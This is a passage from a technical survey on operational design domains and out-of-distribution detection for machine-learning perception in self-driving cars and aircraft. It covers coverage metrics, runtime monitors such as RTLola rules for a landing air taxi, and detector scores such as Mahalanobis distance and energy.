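If the fallback fails as often as the model (r = 30%), the total is 0.649% whatever the detection rate. At a detection rate of 91.5%, the budget is already used up, so the fallback must never fail. At a rate of 97%, the fallback may fail in up to 1.7% of the flagged segments.

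A stop can be one of these failures. A car standing in a motorway lane in dense fog is stable and stopped, but the next vehicle may hit it. The rules do not always deal with this clearly. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Two months earlier, SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on how manufacturers should report failures, had noted that the text did not require them to report a stop in an unsafe location and did not define the term. A companion proposal, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), stated that a vehicle that has left its ODD must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not its design includes a person as a fallback. A developer should therefore define "safe location" in the requirement instead of relying on the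 phrase "safe stop".

The car may also have to drive differently before any alarm, so that it can still reach a safe state when one comes. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) builds this into a controller that repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead. In normal operation, the controller chooses only plans from which the system could still reach a "recovery set", a set of states in which it can remain safe without the learned component. An OOD alarm triggers the move to this set. The method guarantees with high probability that the system stays within its safety limits, even if the neural network fails. This guarantee depends on detecting when the network's error exceeds a chosen bound, so the method still needs a reliable alarm.

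For the car, this could mean driving through a tunnel without a hard shoulder slowly enough to reach the exit using its other sensors. If no such speed exists, the tunnel does not belong in the ODD.

### When normal operation may resume

The end of an alarm does not prove that the car is back inside its domain. A detector with a 91.5% detection rate misses 8.5% of segments outside the domain, so a car that resumed normal operation after every segment without an alarm would do so about five times during ten minutes of fog. Waiting for six such segments in a row would make this mistake extremely unlikely if the misses were independent, but a detector that misses a patch of fog once may keep missing it for a whole minute. A second source of evidence, such as a visibility sensor, is therefore more useful than a longer wait.

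Waiting also makes false alarms more disruptive. If each alarm suspends normal operation for a minute, 18 false alarms an hour could take up to 18 minutes of every hour, while one false alarm every ten hours would take only one minute in those ten hours.

*Towards Safe World Models* measures recovery time from the moment a system enters an unsafe or degraded mode until it is back in both the prescribed safe state and the prescribed operating mode. By this measure, a car that has stopped safely beside the road has not yet recovered. As an intermediate step after a minimal risk manoeuvre, the EU regulation allows an operator on board or at a remote site to ask the stationary vehicle to move itself to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. The requirement should state who may authorise such a move and who decides that the car may return to normal operation.

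### The rewritten requirement

The following version is for the self-driving car in the example, and its figures, like the inputs, are made up. It covers only two kinds of departure, but a real requirement would need to cover more.

1. **Domain.** Domain D consists of European public roads with a visibility of at least 200 m and signs whose types appear in version 3 of the sign list. The car drives itself at no more than 70 km/h.
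2. **Departures.** The detector shall recognise fog with a visibility below 150 m and signs whose types are not on the list. Testers shall not count segments with a visibility between 150 m and 200 m.
3. **Unit.** Testers shall divide recordings into segments of ten seconds and start a new segment whenever the car enters or leaves D. They shall ignore departures shorter than two seconds.
4. **Detection.** For each kind of departure, the detector shall flag at least 97% of all segments, and at least 97% of those in which the recogniser is wrong.
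5. **False alarms.** The detector shall flag at most 0.028% of segments inside D, which is one in ten hours. Alarms that clause 8 keeps active after the car has returned to D do not count.
6. **Delay.** An alarm counts as a detection only if it is active within two seconds of the start of the segment. The car shall not act on a reading that raises the speed limit until those two seconds have passed.
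7. **Response.** Within 0.5 seconds of an alarm, the car shall stop using the recogniser's output. For an unlisted sign, it shall keep the last confirmed limit. In fog, it shall take limits from its map and slow to 50 km/h or less, and if the fog lasts longer than a minute, it shall stop outside the traffic lanes. The car shall exceed the actual speed limit or come into conflict with other traffic in at most 1.5% of flagged segments outside D.
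8. **Recovery.** After fog, the car may use the recogniser again once the detector has been silent for 60 seconds and a separate sensor has measured a visibility of at least 200 m. After a stop, a remote operator must also agree.
9. **Detector failure.** If the detector produces no result for 0.5 seconds, the car shall respond as it does to fog.
10. **Confidence.** The developer shall show that the car meets each rate in clauses 4, 5 and 7 with 95% confidence, using recordings that played no part in developing the recogniser or the detector.
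11. **Review.** The developer shall recalculate the rates once a year and after any change to the recogniser, the detector, the camera or the sign list.

The second half of clause 4 makes the assumption of independence unnecessary. The 1.5% limit in clause 7 is slightly below the calculated 1.7%, which leaves room for the few cases where a false alarm leads to a dangerous response. Clause 6 deals with harm before the alarm, because even a good detector needs time to raise it, and a misread sign could otherwise make the car accelerate at once. Clause 9 is included because monitors can fail too, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out.

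If no available detector can meet both clauses 4 and 5, the developer can exclude more roads from the ODD, improve the recogniser so that it makes fewer errors in fog, or choose a milder response so that more false alarms are tolerable. Each change alters an input to the calculation, so the developer must derive the rates again. Simply lowering the 97% to whatever the detector achieves would leave the 0.1% budget unjustified.

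## Recording the domain covered by the training data and checking it in operation

The rewritten requirement describes the sign recogniser's domain in two sentences, which is enough for a reader but not enough to build a detector. Developers also have to turn "a visibility of at least 200 m" into something the car can measure, and know which parts of the domain their training images cover. Both tasks require a written record of the domain, which later supplies the limits that a monitor checks on the road.

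### Parameters and their ranges

Most teams start with a list of parameters and a permitted range for each. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts the parameters into three groups: the environment (air temperature, image brightness), the operation (altitude, speed) and the health of the system. The last group is easy to forget, but a team that trains a recogniser only on images from clean, new cameras has limited its training domain to such cameras, whether or not it records this. Where it matters, the record should also state how often each value occurs.

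It is also useful to list the real conditions that the system may encounter. ISO 21448, the standard behind the SOTIF process, calls these the "target operational domain" and distinguishes them from the ODD. According to *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024), designers should bring the ODD as close to these conditions as they can, and must ensure that the system does not operate outside the ODD. The difference between the two lists gives a first idea of q, the share of operation outside the domain, which developers need to calculate a detection rate.

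Kaakai and colleagues illustrate their record with an ML component for aircraft take-off. Its domain has two parameters: speed from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and altitude from 1,300 ft below sea level to 15,000 ft. The developers have too little data from below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of 0 ft and above. The written limits may also be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so designers who meant to include them may discover only in service that the limit should have been Mach 0.5.

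Relative to the model's domain, an input falls into one of these categories:

| Category | Meaning | Example from the take-off domain |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | inside the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | several parameters at their limits at once | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | a corner that does not occur in practice | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
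| Outlier | outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | an outside value that an error has moved inside | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, recorded as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | inside according to the listed parameters, but outside if the list were complete | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

The novelty example needs some explanation. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number there. A model that receives only Mach number and altitude cannot take the temperature into account, and in the example its response at Mach 0.3 is one that suits Mach 0.225. (No realistic change in temperature has so large an effect, so the figures are only illustrative.)

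A monitor that compares each reading with its limits detects the outlier in the table. It accepts the inlier, because 2,000 ft is an ordinary altitude, and it accepts the novelty for a similar reason. It also accepts the infeasible corner, because Mach 0 and 15,000 ft are each within range. Accepting that corner is harmless if the combination never occurs, but many combinations that do occur are also missing from the training data.

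### Covered values and missing combinations

Suppose the sign recogniser's dataset contains thousands of night images and thousands of fog images, but the team took all the fog images by day. The ranges for light and visibility both look complete, although the model has never trained on images of foggy nights. Checking every combination soon becomes unmanageable, because ten parameters with five bins each give almost ten million combinations.

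Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a way to keep the count feasible. The researchers, who work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), first merge parameters that describe much the same condition, such as the type and intensity of rain. They then work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other and remove the combinations that cannot occur or pose no danger. Finally they divide each parameter into bins and count the combinations that contain at least one record:

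coverage = covered combinations / remaining combinations.

They accept only a coverage of 1. The count also shows which combinations are empty, and a team can turn each one into a new scenario.

Stefani and colleagues tried this on VerticalCAS, an experimental system whose neural network advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. The network's five inputs are the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until the two aircraft are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing these inputs into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins gives 55,296,000 combinations. They used a single bin for the intruder's vertical speed, because the intruder always flew level in the simulations, and another single bin for the previous advice, because it does not describe where the aircraft are. That left 192,000 combinations.

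Physics removed more. The system's own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 ft per minute, or about 53 ft per second, and the researchers count a vertical separation below 100 ft as a near collision. With τ seconds left, an intruder is therefore a danger only if its relative altitude is at most

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet.

Ten seconds before the closest point, that is about 633 ft. At 26 seconds or more, the whole altitude range counts. The researchers also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations.

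A large dataset can cover little of its domain. Stefani and colleagues' database held 1.97 million rows, but these covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.4%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 relevant ones (2.6%). They expected a low figure because nobody had designed the simulations for coverage.

The altitude limit is the more convincing of the two removals because it follows from what the aircraft can physically do. An aircraft that is moving away from the intruder can still turn back, possibly because of the system's advice. If it is 200 ft below the intruder and descending, a wrong instruction to climb could cause a collision, yet the method removes this state from the combinations that need a test. A team that copies the method should probably keep such states.

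A combination counts as covered if it appears in at least one row. Stefani and colleagues stress that this proves only that someone has tried the combination, not that the model behaves correctly there. They counted verification data, but developers can count training data the same way.

Even complete coverage can hide a lopsided dataset. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in the companion paper *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compared how often each value occurred with how often it should. One of their measures was the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

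D = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P(x) is the intended share of records in bin x and Q(x) the actual share. D is 0 for a perfect match, and they treat 0.5 or more as a failure. The rows filled about 90% of the bins for relative altitude, over a wider range than in the first paper, but D was 1.04. Most rows lay within 500 ft of the aircraft's own altitude, whereas the target was a much broader bell curve. The researchers had chosen that curve by expert judgement and not from recorded traffic, so the failure means only as much as their assumption.

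A second measure, Cramér's V, was 0.17 for the same altitude data, a rating of "good". This value is hard to believe. By the paper's formula, it would mean that moving about 8% of the rows to other bins could produce a perfect match, whereas data clustered so tightly would need many more rows moved.

The comparison should also identify records in the dataset that fall outside the declared domain, since counting them towards coverage would make the dataset look better than it is. Many of the simulation rows describe moments after the two aircraft had passed each other, and only 64% of the runway training images that Dario and colleagues used were inside the declared ODD.

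### Drawing the boundary around the data

These methods all start with limits that experts have chosen. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen and three colleagues at DLR work the other way round and build the domain from the records. After removing duplicates, they treat each record as an anchor point x_i, for example one combination of altitude, vertical speed and time. Every anchor has a local affinity, which measures how close a new input x lies to it:

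α_i(x) = exp(−½ Σ_k (x_k − x_ik)² / w_ik).

Here k runs over the parameters, and w_ik determines how far the anchor's influence reaches along parameter k. The affinity is 1 at the anchor itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The method then combines all the local affinities into one:

α(x) = 1 − Π_i (1 − α_i(x)).

If an input has affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two anchors, and all other anchors are too far away to matter, its combined affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. This is higher than either affinity alone because two nearby anchors are better evidence than one that the input is inside the domain. The input counts as inside if its combined affinity is at least a threshold ζ, so it is inside at ζ = 0.5 but outside at ζ = 0.99.

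Weak affinities also add up. Twenty anchors at 0.2 each give 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 0.99, so an input that isn't close to any record can appear to be well inside the domain. The result therefore depends heavily on the widths w_ik. Christensen and colleagues derive them from the typical gap between neighbouring anchors. Closely spaced anchors get wide functions that bridge the gaps, while isolated anchors get narrow ones, so that one odd record does not add a large region to the domain. In a test on a 10-by-10 square with a known boundary, with fixed widths, the accepted region extended up to 3.4 units past the boundary as the number of anchors grew. The derived widths reduced this to 0.1 units.

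To set the threshold ζ, the team decides what share of genuine in-domain records it is willing to reject, and sets some records aside to measure this. With 999 such records and a limit of 10%, ζ is the 100th-lowest affinity among them. A future record from the same source then falls below ζ with a probability of at most 10%. The sign recogniser's limit of one false alarm in 3,600 segments would need at least 3,599 records, as varied as future driving. The method guarantees a limit on false alarms but not a detection rate. However, a team can supply records that it knows lie outside the domain, and the method then narrows the most influential functions around each of them until the affinity there is low enough.

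Christensen and colleagues compared their kernel method with the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data. They used artificial domains with known shapes, 1,000 anchors and ζ = 0.5. They scored each estimated region by dividing the area it shared with the true domain by the total area the two covered. For a domain of two separate discs, the kernel method scored 86% and the hull 49%. For a banana-shaped domain, the scores were 78% and 34%. For a ring, both scored about 90%, but the hull's errors lay deeper inside the hole.

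Two standard statistical estimators separated points inside the domain from points outside it slightly better than the kernel method did on all the two-dimensional shapes. The kernel method's appeal for certification is that its boundary is reproducible and its procedure for excluding known bad regions provably terminates. It performed much worse in five dimensions than in two, accepting 86% of the points outside the true region at ζ = 0.5, though a threshold set with held-out records rejected at least 94% of outside points in a separate test that included the five-dimensional domain.

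The aviation tests used 622,110 anchors for VerticalCAS and 385,925 for its horizontal counterpart. With the threshold set for 10% false alarms, more than 99% of the points the method accepted lay inside the known ODD. However, it accepted only 59% of the test points inside the ODD for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of it. These rejections are correct for a check of the training domain but false alarms for a check of the ODD. There would probably be fewer of them in flight, because the researchers spread half of their test points evenly over the parameter ranges, and real encounters are not evenly spread.

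In another test, Christensen and colleagues removed every VerticalCAS record with at most 300 ft of vertical separation and at most 8 seconds to the closest point, then checked how many points from this gap each method accepted. Separate ranges for altitude and time would have accepted all of them, because both values occur elsewhere in the data, though not together. The convex hull accepted 55% and the kernel method 4.2%. The kernel method accepted only 0.55% when it was also given records from the gap as known outside examples, but a team can provide these only if it already knows about the gap.

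The method finds where data are dense, but Christensen and colleagues point out that a system is not necessarily safe there. A dangerous condition that appears in the records ends up inside the boundary. They have also not tested the method with mislabelled records or with operating conditions that have changed since the recording. Deriving the ODD from the data also risks circular reasoning, because the data will then cover the ODD by construction. To see what is missing, a team still needs an independent description of the conditions in which the system will operate.

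The method also requires each record to consist of only a few numbers. It was already hard to apply with five parameters, and a camera image consists of millions of numbers. Developers of a camera-based component therefore have to describe the circumstances in which the camera took the image, or reduce the image to a few measured properties.

### A monitor for a landing air taxi

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, did both. Their network looks for people in images from a downward-facing camera on an air taxi, so that the aircraft can abort a landing if someone is on the pad. Following EASA's terms, they wrote down one domain for the whole aircraft and a narrower one for the network:

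| Parameter | Aircraft (OD) | Person detector (ODD) | Source of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0–100 m | 20–50 m | satellite navigation and a terrain map |
| Speed | 0–15 m/s | 0–10 m/s | flight controller |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° | the aircraft's tilt |
| Location | Cochstedt airfield | four overlapping zones on the airfield | satellite navigation |
| Light and weather | daylight, good weather | no limits listed | no direct measurement |

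Each limit affects what the network sees. People look smaller from higher up, speed blurs them, and a tilted camera shows them from an unfamiliar angle. The zones restrict the background to the plain surfaces of the airfield, without trees, streets or cars. Position serves as a substitute for a description of the background because the aircraft can easily measure its position, while listing everything that may appear in a background would be very hard. The team based the limits on the available training data and its own engineering judgement.

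A sensor reading may need processing before it gives the parameter to be checked. For example, satellite navigation measures altitude above a mathematical model of the Earth's shape, so to get height above the ground, the monitor looks up the height of the terrain at the aircraft's position and subtracts it.

To check height, speed and camera angle, the monitor uses RTLola, a language for rules about streams of sensor readings. In RTLola, the limits in the table could look like this:

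```
input height: Float64
input speed: Float64
input tilt: Float64
output inside := height >= 20.0 && height <= 50.0
    && speed <= 10.0 && tilt >= -10.0 && tilt <= 10.0
trigger !inside "outside the ODD"
```

An input line names a stream of readings, an output line computes a new stream from them, and a trigger raises an alarm when its condition is true. An engineer can review these rules line by line, because no part of them comes from training.

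Rules can also cover combinations. How fast the ground moves across an image depends on speed divided by height. At 10 m/s and 50 m this ratio is 0.2 per second, but at 10 m/s and 20 m it is 0.5, so the blur could be two and a half times as strong although both points satisfy the rules above. Every test flight that Torens and colleagues planned inside the ODD flew at 5 m/s and at a height of 20 m or more, which gives a ratio of at most 0.25. One more line would keep the network within what those flights covered:

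```
trigger speed > 0.25 * height "ground moving too fast"
```

RTLola rules can also refer to earlier readings and time windows, so developers could use them for a clause like the sign recogniser's, which ignores departures shorter than two seconds.

A second monitor examines the images themselves. It computes four properties, each on a scale from 0 to 1, which the team selected after interviewing experts on perception:

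- Brightness is the average grey value of the pixels. Extreme values suggest underexposure or overexposure.
- Saturation is the average strength of the colours, which haze reduces.
- Entropy stands in for contrast. If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, the entropy is −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), divided by 8, its maximum for 256 grey values.
- The edge value is the share of pixels at which a filter finds a sharp change in brightness.

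Fixed limits on these properties remove very dark or very blurred images. The monitor can also compare each property with its distribution in the training images and reject an image whose value lies at either end of the distribution, where there are few training images. This comparison examines one property at a time, so the team also calculates a single distance between the image and the training images that accounts for how the four properties vary together.

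The system treats the network's detections as trustworthy only if they pass both monitors' checks. If they don't, a warning light comes on, and a counter shows how many images from the last 30 seconds fell outside the ODD. The pilot can always look at the camera image, which matters because a discarded result must never be mistaken for an empty landing pad. An air taxi without a pilot would have to treat each discarded result as a reason not to land.

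### The flight tests

In October 2022 the DLR team flew a six-rotor drone over the airfield twelve times, with mannequins in place of people. The team kept the route the same but varied the height from 10 to 80 m, flew at 5 or 15 m/s, and twice tilted the camera by 45°. On six of the flights, the team deliberately took the drone outside the ODD. From the 6,993 images, the team picked 587 at random and labelled the 684 objects in them by hand.

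Over all the labelled images, 74% of the network's detections were correct, and it found 51% of the mannequins. In the images inside the ODD, 96% of its detections were correct, and it found 87% of the mannequins. So the limits on height, speed and angle separate images the network handles well from those it handles badly. The size of the improvement depends on how many bad flights the team chose to include. The published results also omit how many correct detections the filter discarded, so readers can't work out how much the filter reduces availability.

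The remaining errors matter more for safety. Even inside its operational design domain, the network missed 13% of the mannequins. A check of the flight conditions cannot catch those misses, so it cannot make the network safe enough to clear a landing on its own. The network can process up to 15 images a second, so it has many chances to detect each person. But if it misses someone because of their clothes or posture, it may well miss them again in the next image.

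The last flight tested the image monitor. The team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the picture and flew at 40 m and 5 m/s, so the navigation readings were all normal. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly differed from those on the other flights. The edge value was at most 0.01 in the blurred images and at least 0.1 in the others, so any threshold between those values would have separated the two groups. The result is encouraging but covers only one kind of blur over one airfield. The same threshold may not work elsewhere, because a slightly blurred image of a busy street may contain more edges than a sharp image of bare concrete.

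The height limits also mean that the network is outside its ODD for the last 20 m of a landing. The decision to land must therefore be based on images taken from higher up, and someone could walk onto the pad after the last of these. The monitors were not connected to the autopilot at the time of the tests, so the flights could not test how the aircraft would handle this.

### What nobody listed or measured

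A rule can only use parameters that someone has put on the list. Kaakai and colleagues argue that a monitor may be unable to detect novelty, because if developers could detect it, they would already have included the missing parameter. This goes slightly too far, since teams can overlook quantities that their sensors already measure. For example, aircraft routinely measure air temperature, so the take-off model could have received it. Until someone notices the omission, no rule will cover temperature, and the monitor will accept every input that differs from the training data only in temperature.

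SMIRK's detector rejected a construction worker who satisfied every condition in its ODD, possibly because of his clothing. The list of conditions for the whole air taxi includes "good weather", but none of the navigation checks measures it. After a snowfall, the height, speed, angle and position could all be normal. The image monitor might react to the brightness, or the pilot might notice, but neither is guaranteed.

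A listed parameter can also be misread, which produces an inlier. If the terrain map puts the ground 15 m too low, an aircraft at 10 m appears to be at 25 m and the monitor lets the network continue. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing readings from independent sources, and for height a laser rangefinder could provide the second reading. They also note that novelty sometimes causes the model to output a value outside the permitted range. Checking for such values could work for a take-off setting, but not for a person the model overlooks, because a missed detection produces no out-of-range value.

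The team will therefore discover most omissions from the list of parameters only through failures. If the images in which the component missed people share a feature, such as deep shadow, the team can add it to the list, check how much of it the training data contains, and look for a way to measure it. Kaakai and colleagues likewise want developers to analyse unexpected data from operation and update the domain where necessary. The list cannot grow without limit, because each new parameter multiplies the number of combinations to cover.

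### When the training data is unknown

The methods described so far require developers to have the training data. Many teams start with a network that another company has pretrained on a vast collection of images, then train it further on their own images. If the original collection is secret or too large to catalogue, they cannot determine its ranges, count its combinations or use its images as anchor points. In aviation this would be a problem in itself, because EASA's data requirements also cover where the data came from.

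The team can still keep a full record of its own training images, its test images and the exact version of the pretrained network. The test images are the most useful of these. Kläs and colleagues assume that a component fails wherever nobody has tested it, and a team can apply that rule without knowing anything about the pretraining. The requirement should then name the tested domain instead of the training domain, and the detector should compare new inputs with the test records. The detector will reject some inputs that the network could have handled thanks to its pretraining, which reduces availability but does not add to the residual hazard.

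The test images also have to be new to the network. Pretraining may have included any image that was publicly available at the time, so a good score on a public benchmark could partly reflect memorization. The team can avoid this problem by recording its own images after the network's release and never publishing them.

A supplier could publish how many training images fall into each combination of light, weather and region without releasing the images. Buyers could then look for empty combinations. But if the images were collected automatically from the web, nobody may have recorded the visibility, the location or the speed of the camera, so the supplier might be unable to produce these counts.

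## Scoring how unfamiliar a single input is

Written limits miss whatever nobody listed or measured. Researchers have therefore developed detectors that compute a single score for how unfamiliar an image is, using the image itself or the values it produces inside the network. Most of them don't require the developer to know in advance what might be unusual.

### A score and a threshold

The detector computes a score u(x) for an input x and compares it with a threshold T:

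flag x if u(x) > T; otherwise accept it.

Some papers use a score that is high for familiar inputs, which only reverses the comparison. Developers usually choose the threshold T using familiar images kept out of training. Most methods are "post-hoc", which means they work on an already trained network, so a team can add the detector without changing the network's answers.

Researchers usually compare detectors at the setting that accepts 95% of familiar images, and report the share of unfamiliar images that each detector also accepts. Many papers call this share the false positive rate, but in safety terms it is the miss rate (100% minus the detection rate). A detector that flagged images at random would have a miss rate of 95% at this setting.

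### Redrawing the image

An autoencoder compresses an image into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. If engineers train it only on dawn scenes, it should redraw another dawn scene well and a night scene badly. The score is the average squared difference between the n pixel values x_i of the image and the values x̂_i of the copy:

u(x) = (1/n) Σ_i (x_i − x̂_i)².

This method needs training images, but no labels and no examples of unfamiliar conditions.

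Sämann and Gross added such a check to their street-scene network. They first trained the network to label pixels and froze it, so that its labels could not change. They then trained a second output branch to redraw the image from the network's internal representation, which contains a third as many numbers as the image. They measured the quality of the copy in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/u).

A copy with an average squared error of 0.01 scores 20 dB, and one with an error of 0.05 scores 13 dB. Most dawn images scored between 18 and 22 dB, and most images from other conditions between 13 and 20 dB. No threshold separates the two groups, because both include images between 18 and 20 dB. The groups separated completely when Sämann and Gross averaged the score over 50 images, but collecting that many takes ten seconds at the dataset's five images a second.

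Copy quality was also a poor predictor of whether the network labeled an image correctly. Among images from outside the domain, the network tended to be less accurate on those with better copies.

Averaging the error over all pixels makes small objects hard to detect. If an unfamiliar sign fills 1% of the image and its pixels have ten times the usual error, the score rises by only 9%. This is why a cone barely changed the score when SMIRK's team gave its autoencoder the whole camera image. An autoencoder may also redraw an unfamiliar sign well if it consists of familiar colours and edges.

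### Distance in the model's features

An image classifier reduces each image to a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers, called features, before it computes class scores. A detector can measure how far a new image's features are from those of the training images.

The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to a deviation in a direction in which the training data vary little. Suppose there are only two features, with mean (0, 0), variances of 1 and 4, and no covariance. The squared distance of a point (a, b) from the mean is then

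d² = a²/1 + b²/4.

If familiar inputs follow a bell curve in both features, 99% of them have a squared distance below 9.21. The detector therefore accepts the point (2, 2), which has a squared distance of 4 + 1 = 5, and flags (3, 2), which has 9 + 1 = 10. The point (0, 4) is farther from the mean than (3, 2) in a straight line, but its squared distance is only 4 because the second feature normally varies more.

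With many classes, the detector stores a mean μ_c for each class c and one covariance matrix Σ for all of them. The score is the squared distance from the image's feature vector h to the nearest class mean:

u(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

Developers need labelled training images to calculate the means and the matrix, but no unfamiliar images.

The method assumes that the features of each class follow a bell curve and that all classes spread in the same way. Müller and Hein (2025) showed in *Mahalanobis++* that many networks violate both assumptions. They tested networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with unfamiliar images from NINCO, whose makers had checked that no image shows any of those classes. The Mahalanobis detector missed 58.2% of the unfamiliar images with a network called SwinV2-B, but only 31.3% with ViT-B16, which classified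 ordinary images slightly less accurately.

Müller and Hein traced the difference to the length of the feature vector, which varied far more in SwinV2-B than it would if it followed a bell curve. Images with short feature vectors received low scores whether they were familiar or not. This also explains why the detector often accepted plain black or single-colour images, which produce little activity in the network and therefore short feature vectors.

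The remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before calculating anything:

ĥ = h / ‖h‖.

For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, so dividing it by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). Müller and Hein call the resulting detector Mahalanobis++. It reduced the miss rate for SwinV2-B on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. They also ran 17 simple tests with artificial images, counting a miss rate of 10% or more as a failure. On SwinV2-B, the original detector failed ten tests and Mahalanobis++ failed none.

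False alarms were still spread unevenly across classes. On SwinV2-B, the 5% of familiar images that the original detector rejected came from 634 of the 1,000 classes, and the 5% that Mahalanobis++ rejected came from 728. An overall false alarm rate can therefore hide classes that the detector rejects unusually often, as SMIRK's detector rejected the construction worker.

A nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It stores the features of the training images and measures the distance from a new image to the k-th closest of them:

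u(x) = ‖ĥ − ĥ_(k)‖.

With k = 10, for example, the detector accepts an image only if at least ten training images lie within the distance T. The disadvantage is memory use, which matters in a car with little computing power to spare. Storing 1,024 features for each of a million training images takes about 4 GB at four bytes per number, whereas the class means and covariance matrix of a Mahalanobis detector take about 8 MB.

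Developers can also apply the idea of redrawing to features. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, include several such scores in their comparison. The simplest finds the few directions in which the training features vary most, rebuilds a new feature vector from those directions alone, and measures the difference. If P contains these directions and μ is the mean of the training features,

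ĥ_P = P Pᵀ(h − μ) + μ and u(x) = ‖h − ĥ_P‖.

A high score means that the image has features in a combination that rarely occurred in training.

A network learns only the features that help it tell its classes apart, so two signs that differ in some other respect may produce nearly the same features. When they do, no score in this family can separate them, because each relies on the distance between features.

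### The network's own confidence

The cheapest detector uses the classifier's output. With the softmax probabilities p_k for each class k, the score is

u(x) = 1 − max_k p_k.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this check in 2017, and researchers still use it as a baseline. It needs no additional data, training or memory. It fails when the network is confidently wrong, as when it labeled the decorative blue board in India "direction" with 89% confidence.

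Softmax depends only on the differences between the class scores z_k. The energy score, introduced in 2020, also uses their size:

u(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k).

An image with class scores of 5, 2 and 1 has an energy score of −5.07. A second image whose class scores are all 4 lower has an energy score of −1.07. A threshold of −3 would accept the first image and flag the second, although both have the same softmax probabilities.

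Energy does better than maximum softmax on some networks and worse on others, so a team has to test it on its own network. In Müller and Hein's tests, energy missed 34% of unfamiliar images on ViT-B16, compared with 47% for maximum softmax, but 91% on ConvNeXt-B, compared with 61% for maximum softmax.

Confidence is more useful for finding errors on familiar images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple probability scores best separated right answers from wrong ones inside the training domain, on both types of network they tested. A confidence check might therefore catch some common signs that the sign recogniser misreads.

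### Stored ranges of internal values

A box monitor records the lowest and highest value that each internal value of the network took during training, usually separately for each class. If l_i and r_i are the limits for value i in the class that the network has just predicted, the monitor accepts the image only if

l_i ≤ h_i ≤ r_i for every i.

The score u(x) is the number of values outside their range, and T is 0. Outside-the-Box, the monitor that caught the most errors in the comparison by Guérin and colleagues, belongs to this family. It needs one pass through the training images and then only simple comparisons, so it is fast.

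The monitor does not check how the values vary together. Suppose two values each have a variance of 1 and range from −3 to 3, but almost always rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The point (2, −2) is inside the box, although hardly any training images are near it. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 80, compared with about 4 for (2, 2). Developers can reduce the problem by storing several smaller boxes for each class.

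Checking more values also raises more false alarms. If a class has 10,000 training images, a new image of that class has about a 0.02% chance of falling outside the recorded range of any one value. With 1,000 independent values, about 18% of familiar images would fall outside at least one range. Real values are not independent, so the share would be lower, but teams may still need to widen the ranges or tolerate a few values outside them. But a single strange training image can stretch a range so far that the monitor accepts inputs it should flag.

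Rules about neuron values look simple but are hard to review. An engineer can judge whether a height limit of 50 m makes sense, but not whether internal value 417 should stay below 2.3. For this reason, Dario and colleagues consider such rules uninformative for system safety. They also mention monitors that combine boxes with bell curves, which could help with correlated values but would not make the rules easier to review.

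### Disagreement among several models

Several networks trained for the same task usually agree on inputs like their training data. On unfamiliar inputs the training data constrain them less, so their answers may diverge. Let p_m be the probabilities that model m gives to the classes, p̄ their average over M models, and H the entropy, which measures how undecided a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k.

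A common score for disagreement is

u(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m).

If one model gives a 100% probability that a sign means 20 and another gives a 100% probability that it means 70, the average is 50% for each reading and the score is 1. If both models give each reading a probability of 50%, the average is the same, but the score is 0 because their predictions match. Both predictions indicate an ambiguous image, perhaps one in which dirt covers the first digit. This second image is no safer to act on than the first, so the developer should also check H(p̄).

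This method needs no unfamiliar examples, but five models take about five times as much computing time as one. It also fails when all the models make the same mistake. Models trained on the same photographs have the same gaps, and if none of them has a label for a decorative board, they may all label it "direction". Developers can make shared mistakes less likely by using different training data or different sensors for each model.

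### Training a monitor on degraded images

Vardal and colleagues did not measure unfamiliarity at all. They trained a second network to predict how badly poor image quality would affect their speed-limit classifier. For this they used the 25 versions of its test set with different levels of haze and blur. To blur an image, they replaced each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

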